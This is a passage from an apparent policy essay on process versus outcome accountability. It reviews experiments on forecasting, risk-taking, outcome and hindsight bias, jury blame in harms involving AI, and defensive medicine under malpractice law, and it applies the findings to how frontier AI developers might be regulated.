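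The typical error on the new bugs was 6.2 points for people who had justified their judgments, 5.7 for those who had broken them down and 5.5 for the rest. In the elemental version, with 110 people in Basel, errors were 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without. Neither difference is convincing evidence that justification harms accuracy, and the Basel data were about eleven times as likely if justification had no effect as if it improved accuracy. Justifying their judgments made people slightly less confident in them. People who gave fuller reasons were no more accurate than people who gave poor ones.

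This result doesn't directly contradict the finding that process accountability beats outcome accountability on elemental tasks, because the comparison was with people who had no duty to explain. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that both results could be true if process accountability does little and outcome accountability makes people perform worse. But they paid everyone for accuracy, so all their participants were to some extent accountable for outcomes. Writing 20 justifications, with no interview afterwards, may also have put too little pressure on people to change how they thought.

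The value of process accountability also depends on whether the approved process is good. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) used a prediction task with several cues and an element of chance. It found that process accountability led people to stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability led them to stray too far.

A simple case shows both errors. Suppose a rule for predicting which of two events will happen is right 70% of the time. Someone determined to do better, but unable to tell when the rule is wrong, might follow it in only 70% of cases and predict the opposite in the rest. They would be right just 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If conditions change and the rule is now right only 40% of the time, someone who keeps following it does worse than someone who always predicts the opposite, who is right 60% of the time. People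 held accountable for outcomes have a reason to notice the change, but they are also tempted to abandon the rule while it still works.

In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use a rule that the experimenters had given them for a task involving chance. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can push people to look for better methods than the established ones. Looking for one helps only if a better method exists and people get enough feedback to tell it from a lucky guess.

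In two further experiments, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found that group norms focused on oneself reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, and that group norms focused on others reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability. So the same formal rule may have different effects in companies with different cultures. Either error could occur under an AI safety framework, because nobody yet knows how good the prescribed tests are, and new models can make an adequate test obsolete within months.

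### Pooling the experiments

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined the results of nine experiments that compared the two kinds of accountability. Overall, performance was 0.09 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability, where a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.21 in favor of outcome accountability to 0.03 in favor of process accountability, so the data are compatible with no difference.

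They then split the experiments by task complexity. Outcome accountability was ahead by 0.48 standard deviations on the six complex tasks, and process accountability was ahead by 0.96 on the three simple ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the better group outscored about 68% of the other group on complex tasks and about 83% on simple ones. Sharon and colleagues think the difference arises because people have limited mental resources. In their view, a simple task leaves people enough to examine their own method, but a complex task already uses most of those resources, and having to justify the method as well overloads them.

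Managing the risks of frontier AI is complex, but the analysis has errors that make it hard to rely on as a reason to hold developers accountable for outcomes. The table below gives the group sizes that Sharon and colleagues published and the complexity scores their two raters assigned.

| Task | Outcome group | Process group | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting world events | 207 | 215 | 3 (complex) |
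| Predicting job performance, abstract thinking | 39 | 40 | 2 (complex) |
| Predicting job performance, orderly processes | 39 | 40 | 1 (simple) |
| Judging job interviews | 80 | 0 | 1 (simple) |
| Generating product ideas | 37 | 36 | 0 (simple) |
| Negotiating a sales contract | 15 | 15 | 2 (complex) |
| Predicting the popularity of phones | 43 | 44 | 3 (complex) |
| Decision-making simulation, first trial | 44 | 46 | 3 (complex) |
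| Decision-making simulation, second trial | 207 | 215 | 2 (complex) |

The forecasting tournament and the second trial of the simulation are unrelated experiments, but they are listed with the same group sizes. The numbers were probably copied from one row to the other, since the first trial of the simulation involved only 90 people. The row for Brtek and Motowidlo's interview experiment lists nobody in the process group, which is impossible for a comparison of the process and outcome groups. The forecasting row has its columns swapped, because 215 of the people who forecast alone were in the outcome group and 207 were in the process group. The rows add up to 1,362 people, but Sharon and colleagues report a total of 1,080.

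These may be only typing errors. The published confidence intervals are about as wide as expected for 1,080 people and slightly wider than expected for 1,362, which suggests that the calculation used more accurate numbers than those in the table. If so, more than half of the people in the complex group came from the forecasting tournament.

A more serious problem is that results differ widely between experiments. Splitting the experiments by task complexity seems to account for more than half of the original variation, but differences beyond what chance would produce still account for 92% of the variation among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones. The intervals are about as narrow as they would be if every experiment in a group were measuring the same effect, which these figures rule out. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that allowing for these differences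 would widen the interval for complex tasks to more than half a standard deviation either side of the estimate. The true average advantage of outcome accountability on such tasks could then be zero.

The classification is open to question. The raters gave the lowest possible complexity score to inventing product ideas, which many people would call harder than predicting the popularity of phones. The analysis has a single row for de Langhe and colleagues, although they ran three experiments and found that the result depended on the kind of task. It also leaves out two of the early studies that favoured process accountability, one by Simonson and Staw and one by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who had not published enough detail for theirs to be included.

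The analysis is decent evidence that neither kind of accountability is always better, but weak evidence that complexity determines which is better. The three simple tasks are far too few to make the figure of 0.96 reliable. Sluga reviewed a wider set of experiments and judged that direct comparisons tend to favour process accountability, but also noted that there were almost no independent replications.

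### How laboratory accountability differs from the workplace kind

More experiments of this kind would not settle the matter, because the process and outcome groups differ in more than the type of accountability. The process group usually has to guess what the evaluator considers a good method, while the outcome group, as Patil and colleagues point out, often knows the standard it has to meet, such as a statistical model's prediction or an expert's opinion. An experiment could separate the effect of a hidden standard from that of process accountability by telling only half of each group what the standard is.

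Patil and colleagues also suspect that the experimenters treated the process groups with more respect. People who expect an interview about their reasoning may feel that the researchers value their views. Many people under outcome accountability had no interview and just received a bonus if they did well, while the rest had to explain their success or failure to an interviewer. Even small differences in wording could matter, such as "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain". But companies can just as easily impose detailed procedures on employees they don't trust to choose their own, and process accountability of that kind might do much less good.

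The objection about respect is plausible but still a conjecture. Sluga suggests testing it by collecting the instructions from past experiments, having independent readers rate how they come across, and checking whether the ratings predict the size of the effects.

Sluga also sees an advantage in the artificiality of the laboratory, because an arrangement that no employer currently uses may still be worth copying if it improves judgment. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock, who took part in much of this research, said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He thinks accountability works best when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

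AI regulation rarely meets these conditions. A developer that must follow its own published framework knows the standard exactly, and after releasing a model it has a decision to defend. An auditor could more closely match Tetlock's arrangement by questioning a developer's safety staff before a release, without revealing which answer the auditor prefers. The laboratory results are more relevant to that kind of questioning than to a fine for missing a step.

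### A ten-month forecasting experiment

One of the nine experiments that Sharon and colleagues pooled is much closer to real work than the others. The experiment, which Chang and colleagues reported in 2017, was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people gave probabilities for up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. They could change their forecasts until a question closed. Nearly all had a university degree, and 39% had taken part the year before.

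Everyone began with 90 minutes of training that had improved accuracy in earlier years. Its lessons included checking how often similar events had happened before, updating forecasts as news came in and reviewing mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned people to outcome, process or hybrid accountability. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams of about 13. The outcome group could use the training or ignore it, since only their accuracy counted. The researchers scored the process group only on how well they went about forecasting, and told them that bad luck on a question would not lower their score. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process each counted for half.

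The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. Suppose someone gives an event a 75% chance of happening, and so a 25% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fifty-fifty guess on a two-way question scores 0.5, and a forecast made with 100% confidence that turns out wrong scores 2.

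Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes that an event is 75% likely expects a score of 0.375 if they say so (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125). If they exaggerate and say 100%, they expect a score of 0.5, because they have a one in four chance of scoring 2. The researchers scored each forecast every day that a question was open and averaged the results, so people also improved their scores by being right early.

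Scoring the process was harder. The researchers gave each forecaster up to 100 points, half of them for behaviour a computer could count. They chose four measures that had correlated with accuracy in three years of tournament data: how many forecasts a person made per question, how many links they put in their written explanations, how often they clicked on news stories within the tournament's website, and how many substantial comments they wrote. Forecasters knew roughly how this half of the score worked, but not which behaviours counted.

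The other 50 points came from ratings by trained forecasters who were not competing in the experiment. They read each written explanation without seeing who wrote it or what probability went with it, and rated how useful it was and how well it applied the training. On average, about eleven people rated each explanation, and the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters.

The researchers compared the groups by averaging the forecasts within each one and scoring the averages. They also measured how often reading an explanation led a rater to change their own forecast.

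| Kind of accountability | Error of the group's average forecast (Brier score) | Readings that changed a reader's forecast | Solo forecasters who stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% | 86% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% | 82% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% | 78% |

The outcome group was the most accurate and the process group the least. The gap is real but not huge. On two-way questions, someone who always gave the right answer a 63% chance would score 0.28, and someone who gave it about 59% would score 0.33. Individuals in the outcome group had only a small lead over those in the process group, and no lead on one of the two measures of error. Members of the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

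The outcome group's lead grew with time. Individuals under outcome and process accountability were about equally accurate on questions that opened early in the tournament, but those under outcome accountability were more accurate on later questions. The lead of the outcome group's average forecast also grew while a question was open. Most earlier experiments were limited to a single laboratory session, which would probably have missed the difference.

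The process group was the least accurate of the three, even though forecasters who reported using the training were more accurate in every group and the process group had the strongest reason to use it. One explanation comes from Holmström and Milgrom's work on agents with several duties. In earlier years, people who cared about accuracy clicked on more news stories, so clicks predicted accuracy. Rewarding behaviors that go with good forecasting may produce more of those behaviors without improving the forecasts. The same could happen to a safety regulator that counts the tests a developer runs because careful developers have tended to run more of them.

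Differences in feedback might also explain the result. People in the outcome group received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The process group received monthly process scores and could see how questions had turned out, but did not get a detailed breakdown of their own accuracy until the tournament ended. The outcome group may therefore have improved because they learned more about their errors, rather than because they had to answer for them. If so, a process regime that also gave people their accuracy scores, without penalties, might close much of the gap.

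The experiment also judged everyone by accuracy, which was the outcome group's goal. That is a fair test if an organisation only wants accurate forecasts, but organisations also want employees to share what they know, and process accountability did better at this. Explanations by the process and hybrid groups changed readers' minds more often than those by the outcome group (see table). When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the explanation came from. A thousand readings would thus produce about 90 improved forecasts with the process group's explanations and 70 with the outcome group's.

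The explanations were more persuasive, but each change of mind was no more useful. More persuasive explanations could still benefit an AI developer considerably, because colleagues, auditors and regulators need to understand why its safety staff believe that a model is safe. Hybrid accountability looks attractive on these results because it kept most of the outcome group's accuracy and most of the process group's persuasiveness, and the forecasters did not seem to suffer from having two goals. The researchers tested only an equal weighting of the two, so the experiment doesn't show whether another mix would have done better.

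Chang and colleagues also compared accountable forecasters with people who were not held accountable and received no feedback. That group's average forecast had an error of 0.41, compared with 0.28 under outcome accountability. The researchers concluded that outcome accountability had improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability had. But they had not randomly assigned people to the unaccountable group from the same pool as the other forecasters. Many of its members had joined after reading about the tournament in the press, and they faced fewer entry requirements and received no training. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, because untrained people under outcome accountability had an error of 0.27 in a separate comparison, but the lack of feedback and differences in who signed up might. The comparison among outcome, hybrid and process accountability is much more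 reliable because people were randomly assigned to those groups, although somewhat more people dropped out of the process group.

Outcome accountability had nearly ideal conditions in this tournament. There were well over a hundred questions, every one had a clear answer by a fixed date, and people soon found out how they had done. Forecasters could notice that a method was bad and try another. Chang and colleagues thought their results were most relevant to questions with a moderate amount of chance, such as forecasts one or two years ahead. They left open whether the results would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. They also suggested that process accountability may work best where coordination matters most or where good practice reliably leads to good results.

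Some of an AI developer's work resembles the tournament. Staff can predict how often users will get past a new safeguard and learn the answer within weeks. But if they estimate the chance that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe, they may get only one answer, or none.

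## Experiments on risk-taking and on how people assign blame

A developer may estimate a danger correctly and still take the risk if it gains from a release and other people would suffer most of the harm. Researchers have tested whether accountability restrains such risk-taking by letting volunteers gamble with other people's money. They have also studied how clients, jurors and judges assign blame. Accountability for either process or outcomes can go wrong if they blame people for bad luck and excuse reckless decisions.

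### Taking risks at other people's expense

Many companies pay executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares later at today's price. An option gains value when the share price rises and costs its holder nothing when the price falls. Suppose a share is worth €1. A safe project will raise its value by 5%, and a risky one is equally likely to raise or lower it by 30%. Shareholders gain 5 cents per share from the safe project and, on average, nothing from the risky one. An executive with one option gains 5 cents from the safe project but an average of 15 cents from the risky one.

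Lefebvre and Vieider (2012), in *Reining in Excessive Risk Taking by Executives*, recreated this conflict with 78 students in Lyon. Each student ran a company for 15 rounds, received options every round, and held a share in each of the other five companies in their group. Each round, they chose between a steady investment and a volatile one whose average return was always lower. Someone who always chose the steady investment could expect a final company value almost 30 percentage points higher than someone who never did.

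Some of the students knew from the start that the researchers would pick one person in each group at random to explain their choices to the other five. The five would then vote on whether they approved of how that person had run the company, though the vote didn't affect anyone's pay. Students who might have to explain themselves chose the volatile investment 34% of the time, compared with 49% for the other students.

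That is a large effect, given that the students had only a one-in-six chance of having to explain their decisions. The experiment shows that a duty to explain can reduce risk-taking when pay already depends on results. It doesn't show that process accountability does this better than outcome accountability, because the comparison group answered to nobody. The duty also wasn't purely about process, because the shareholders saw the company's share price as well as the decisions. They usually approved, but they voted against one student who had taken large risks and ended with a very low share price, possibly for both reasons. The accountable students had also given their names, whereas nobody could trace the other students' choices to them, so being identifiable may explain part of the effect.

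Pitesa and Thau (2013) ran experiments in which people could benefit themselves by taking risks with other people's money. Power made people more likely to take these risks, and having to answer for their procedure restrained them more than having to answer for the outcome. In 13 studies with 26,880 observations, Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan (2024) found that dominant people, who tend to be forceful and controlling, were more willing to take risks that others would bear and put outcomes before processes. If companies tend to promote such people, judging them only by results would do little to change how they think.

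### Outcome bias

A 55-year-old man had to stop working because of a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The quality of that decision depends on the odds and on how much the man would gain, not on whether he survives.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave this case and others to 20 students, who rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time, the failed one higher 9% of the time, and the two equally the rest of the time.

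Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result even when everything needed to judge the decision itself is known. Without that information, a bad result can be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space-shuttle accident, after which it makes sense to suspect a bad decision and hold an inquiry. Similarly, if the physician might have known something that the students did not, a death would have been a reasonable clue that the risk was higher than it seemed. Baron and Hershey ruled out this explanation for the students' judgments by telling them everything relevant that the physician knew.

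People may learn to judge decisions by their results because doing so usually works, and then apply the rule where it doesn't. A bad result also draws attention to arguments that already existed. When a patient dies in surgery that carried an 8% risk of death, that risk looks like a more important objection than it did before.

Each student in the original experiment saw both versions of a case, and many repeated their first answer from memory, which probably made the bias look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people who each saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Success raised ratings of the decision by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated the successful decision about 0.64 standard deviations higher. So an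 evaluator who sincerely promises to judge only the process may still be influenced by the outcome.

### Serving a biased evaluator

Outcome bias does more damage if it also changes how people behave when they expect to be judged. Three experiments in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* tested this by pairing clients with decision-makers. Each decision-maker learned whether the client preferred high or low risk, then chose for the client between two lotteries with the same average payoff, one riskier than the other. The client then rated the decision-maker from 1 to 7. Decision-makers could control whether they followed the client's preference, but the payoff depended on luck.

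In the first two experiments, clients saw both the decision-maker's choice and the payoff. Their ratings were only feedback in the first experiment. In the second, the ratings determined the decision-makers' pay, with the best-rated of 12 earning €20 and the bottom four earning nothing. In each experiment, some groups also saw a ranking of all the clients' payoffs, which contained no information about how well any decision-maker had chosen.

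| Use of the ratings | Payoffs shown | Extra rating for following the client's wishes | Extra rating for an above-average payoff | Choices that followed the client's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | The client's own | 1.15 | 1.72 | 75.7% |
| Feedback only | Everyone's | 1.09 | 1.71 | 66.0% |
| Determined pay | The client's own | 0.38 | 1.78 | 76.1% |
| Determined pay | Everyone's | 0.14 | 2.64 | 56.5% |

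Decision-makers followed their clients' wishes more often when they were rated, even if the ratings did not affect their pay. They did so 75.7% of the time when clients rated them and saw only their own payoffs, compared with 66.7% without ratings. When the ratings determined pay, clients gave decision-makers very little credit for following their wishes and rated them almost entirely on luck. The first experiment took place online and the second in a laboratory, so money may not be the only reason for the difference.

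When pay was linked to the ratings, decision-makers served their clients worse only if people could also see everyone's payoffs. In that case, they followed their clients' wishes 56.5% of the time, and only 38.6% of the time when they themselves had preferred the other level of risk. Those who had earlier been rewarded in the ratings for following the client's wishes were more likely to do so again, which suggests that biased ratings caused part of the decline. But seeing the rankings may also have contributed, because in the first experiment the rankings made decision-makers serve clients worse without making the ratings any more biased.

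Clients in the third experiment saw only the payoff, and they gave the best ratings for high payoffs whichever level of risk they had wanted. Clients who wanted low risk should have been suspicious of a very high payoff, because it probably came from the risky lottery. Investors who see a developer's profits but not the risks behind them could make the same mistake.

### Judging negligence after the harm

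Negligence law asks courts to do something that these clients found difficult, which is to judge a decision by what was known at the time when they already know the result. American lawyers often describe reasonable care with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

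People who know that a harm occurred tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. A juror can also have outcome bias, which affects the verdict even when everyone agrees on the probability.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested Hand's formula on 76 Stanford students. A city had to decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 each winter to watch a drawbridge and raise it if a flood threatened. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery. They heard essentially the same evidence, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring an operator.

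In one version of the trial, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. This made no real difference, since 56% found the city liable with the warning and 58% without it.

The evidence put the risk fairly close to the 10% threshold. For example, the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though it had never risen as high as the new bridge. A modest change in the perceived risk could therefore reverse a verdict, and the gap might be smaller in a case where the risk was further from the threshold.

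It can also be reasonable to raise an estimate of the risk after a flood. Someone who thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 5% or 15% would estimate it at 10% beforehand and 12.5% after a flood in the first year. But the jurors had instructions to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the planners may have been the biased ones, if people underestimate dangers that haven't yet occurred. In either case, a defendant whose choice seemed reasonable at the time could lose in court.

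The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of his experiment and two failed ones. Evidence that outcomes influence judgments of negligence is stronger. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In one scenario, a farmer spends money on kitchens for her workers' lodgings instead of on flood barriers. People who read that a flood then killed three of the residents rated her 0.61 standard deviations more negligent than people who read that no flood came.

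When people saw both versions side by side, about 80% judged the farmer equally negligent in each. Most people therefore seem to believe that the result should not affect a finding of negligence, even though it affects their judgment when they see only one version. Only about half wanted the same punishment in both cases.

Kneer and Skoczeń then tried to reduce the bias. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped only a little. Describing both possible outcomes before revealing the real one worked better. Testimony from an expert witness that the chance of a flood had been 5% worked best. With that testimony, the outcome had no clear effect on judgments of negligence, and its effects on blame and punishment fell by about half.

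Professional judges can also show hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which judges who knew that harm had occurred were more likely to find negligence, because they believed they would have foreseen the harm. In a separate experiment about a railway accident, judges showed less hindsight bias than citizens eligible for jury service.

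If courts behave like these volunteers, a negligence rule will work partly like strict liability, because a developer that took reasonable care may still have to pay after a disaster. Kamin and Rachlinski expect potential defendants to respond by spending more on precautions than the risks justify. That is plausible if extra precautions would persuade a jury. But if a jury would find almost any developer negligent after a disaster, the developer gains less from taking care. This matters most for a company that couldn't pay the full damages, because it already has too little reason to take care.

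Expert testimony would be less helpful in a case about frontier AI, because experts disagree widely about the probability of serious harm. A risk assessment written before a model's release could at least show what the developer believed at the time, but the developer would have had a reason to understate the risk. Auditors or regulators who check the developer's precautions before release avoid hindsight bias because they don't yet know the outcome, but those who investigate after an incident are exposed to the same bias as a jury, particularly if the safety rules are vague.

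However, courts shouldn't always ignore outcomes. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, discusses cases in which a police officer shot someone and says the person appeared to be reaching for a weapon. Most American courts exclude evidence that the person turned out to be unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. But that evidence is relevant to whether the officer is telling the truth, since an unarmed person is less likely to have made such a movement. Similarly, if a developer testifies that it tested a safeguard thoroughly, but users defeated the safeguard within an hour of release, the failure is some evidence that the testing was not thorough.

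### Blame when an AI system causes harm

Jurors also have to divide responsibility among the parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people do this when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories of accidental harm: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. The jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company that deployed it and the system itself.

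About 36% of jurors assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. They did so more often in the two stories where the deployer had contributed to the harm. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties.

Jurors usually assigned at least part of the AI system's share of the fault to someone other than the company that deployed it. One juror did reason that the company should answer for the system, much as an employer answers for an employee, writing, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Three jurors first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way and then made different changes.

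| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave all of the AI system's share to the deployer. The second divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, so everyone's share rose. The third gave the victim and the user more than a proportional share, and the deployer had less fault than before. In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI system, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. In 27%, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share.

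The 73% figure indicates a problem only if the deployer should take on all of the AI system's fault. The 27% figure is harder to dismiss, because removing the AI system and keeping the other parties' shares in the same proportion would not produce it. If a court reduces damages by the victim's share of fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss would recover $15,000 less under the third juror's revision.

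Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the legal result they want. In some American states, a victim who bears half or more of the fault receives nothing. A victim with a $100,000 loss would receive $51,000 if 49% at fault and nothing if 50% at fault. Under other rules, a defendant whose share of the fault passes a threshold may also have to pay the other defendants' shares. In the last stage, some jurors learned about one of four such rules and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed who would pay what.

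Jurors rarely moved across a threshold. Those who had learned of a rule with a threshold did so in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 for those who had not. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they increased findings on the side that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Many jurors were not close to a threshold to begin with, so the experiment might have missed a stronger tendency in close cases.

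None of the jurors who crossed a threshold mentioned the money. One reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% while giving almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe. The story included no such detail. If real jurors did this, their stated findings about a company's conduct would partly reflect what they thought the victim deserved.

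The study has no separate role for a company that trains a model which another company deploys, so it applies most directly to a developer that offers its own model to the public. Harm occurred in every story, so the study can't show how much hindsight affected the verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim recover full damages from any careless deployer or user, after a deduction for the victim's own fault. This would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

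### Distrust and the choice between process and outcomes

People also disagree about whether to judge others by process or outcomes. Tetlock and colleagues (2013) found that liberal and conservative American managers wanted strict outcome accountability for the groups they distrusted, and evidence of cheating did not lead them to agree. Patil and colleagues explain that managers often assume outcome accountability is harder to game, so they think it is more suitable for people they consider dishonest. That assumption is questionable, because the cheating that managers read about in the 2013 study took place under outcome accountability.

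Evidence that a developer trained an AI model to pass a safety test without making it safer could divide people in the same way. Those who distrust AI companies might demand heavier penalties for failure, while those who trust them might blame the test.

Liberal and conservative managers did agree when they had clear evidence of whether the employees were trustworthy and how closely success depended on effort. Both are in dispute for AI developers. Independent checks on whether companies report incidents honestly would help show whether they can be trusted. It is harder to find out how much a developer's safety work reduces the chance of serious harm.

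### From volunteers to companies

The evidence about evaluators is easier to apply to AI than the evidence about risk-takers. Outcome bias appeared among students and online volunteers of all ages, and knowing the result also influenced professional judges, so the use of students is not a serious objection to those findings. The Lyon students, however, were only playing executives, in a game that lasted less than an hour and had no competitors, lawyers or board of directors.

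The students' stakes were also small. Each started with five €1 shares and options on similar amounts, so giving up some profit to avoid embarrassment cost little. An AI executive may hold shares worth many millions and expect a rival to release a similar model within weeks. Rewards that large could outweigh the wish to look responsible. But executives also have reputations to protect, and they may face more intimidating questioners than five fellow students, including courts, legislators and the press.

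Companies also make decisions in groups. Colleagues can notice a danger that one person missed, but each of them may take less care because somebody else has approved the release. The Lyon students knew they might have to explain their own choices in person. A company can send a lawyer or a spokesperson instead, and the engineer or manager who took the risk may never have to explain it.

Unlike the mock jurors in these experiments, real jurors deliberate, and Kamin and Rachlinski did not know whether deliberation would reduce hindsight bias or strengthen it. They also note that most civil cases settle before trial. A developer's incentives therefore depend largely on what its lawyers think a court would decide. If the lawyers expect judges and juries to show hindsight bias, the developer has a reason to prepare for it before anything goes wrong, by taking more care or by producing records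 that will look good in court.

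## Field evidence on blame and defensive behaviour, mainly from medicine

Doctors have long faced the same choice between taking more care and preparing a defence. American patients can sue doctors who injure them through negligence, which in medicine means falling short of professional standards. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 31% of American physicians have faced a malpractice suit at some point in their careers, although more than 70% of those suits ended without a payment.

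Medicine is the best-studied case because American states write their own malpractice laws and have changed them at different times, often by capping damages. Hospitals also record each patient's treatment and outcome. Researchers can compare a state that changed its law with states that didn't, before and after the change. This accounts for lasting differences between states and any national trend, but it assumes that treatment and outcomes would have followed the same trend in all of the states if the law hadn't changed.

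Much of the research is about defensive medicine, in which a doctor can order tests mainly to avoid blame, or can avoid risky patients and procedures. Surveys are little help in measuring it, since their estimates of the share of doctors who practise it range from 6.7% to 99.8%, according to *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia*. Doctors who aren't financially liable for malpractice can also act defensively, for instance for fear of bad publicity or a dissatisfied patient. To find out how much lawsuits add to defensive medicine, researchers need to compare similar patients who differ in whether they can sue.

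### Doctors whom some patients cannot sue

Active-duty members of the US military can't sue over treatment in a military hospital, but they can sue over treatment in a civilian one. Their relatives can sue in both cases. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these rules to estimate how doctors act when they can't be sued.

Suppose a hospital stay costs an average of $9,000 for service members on base and $10,000 for those off base. Liability might explain the $1,000 gap, but so might other differences between military and civilian hospitals. Suppose also that stays by relatives, who can sue in both places, cost $9,500 on base and $10,000 off base. Immunity can't explain the relatives' $500 gap, so subtracting it from the service members' gap leaves an estimated effect of $500, or 5% of the off-base cost. The comparison with relatives is needed because the two kinds of hospital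 do differ. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2020), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found that childbirth care off base was slightly more intensive and had better outcomes.

Frakes and Gruber also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many service members into civilian hospitals where they could sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes the results, based on the records of nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. By either method, immunity lowered inpatient spending by about 5%. Patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, and the researchers found no sign that they were more likely to die or return to hospital. RevCycleIntelligence reported that the effect was larger in states without damage caps, as one would expect if fear of lawsuits caused it.

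These results suggest that some tests protected doctors without helping patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of the researchers stressed that the effect on spending was limited. The effect might differ elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary rather than be paid for each extra test. Service members are also healthier than most people, and healthy patients seldom die or return to hospital, so a small decline in safety would be hard to detect.

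Childbirth gave the opposite result. Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, compared births to the same mother under different arrangements and again used the hospital closures. Immunity led to more caesareans and more intensive treatment, with no measurable harm. So the threat of a lawsuit apparently made doctors do less, possibly because a caesarean has its own risks and can lead to a lawsuit, whereas an unnecessary blood test rarely does.

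Other studies of childbirth are just as divided. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted 10 findings that liability reforms reduced intensive procedures, 10 that the reforms increased them, and 30 that showed no clear effect. Defensive medicine therefore shouldn't be equated with overtreatment. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend, which may be more treatment or less.

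### Damage caps and preventable injuries

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found evidence that patients are worse off when a state reduces liability, which suggests that liability does more than produce wasteful tests. They studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 on damages for non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering. The researchers tracked preventable injuries in hospital, including objects left inside patients after surgery and bloodstream infections from catheters.

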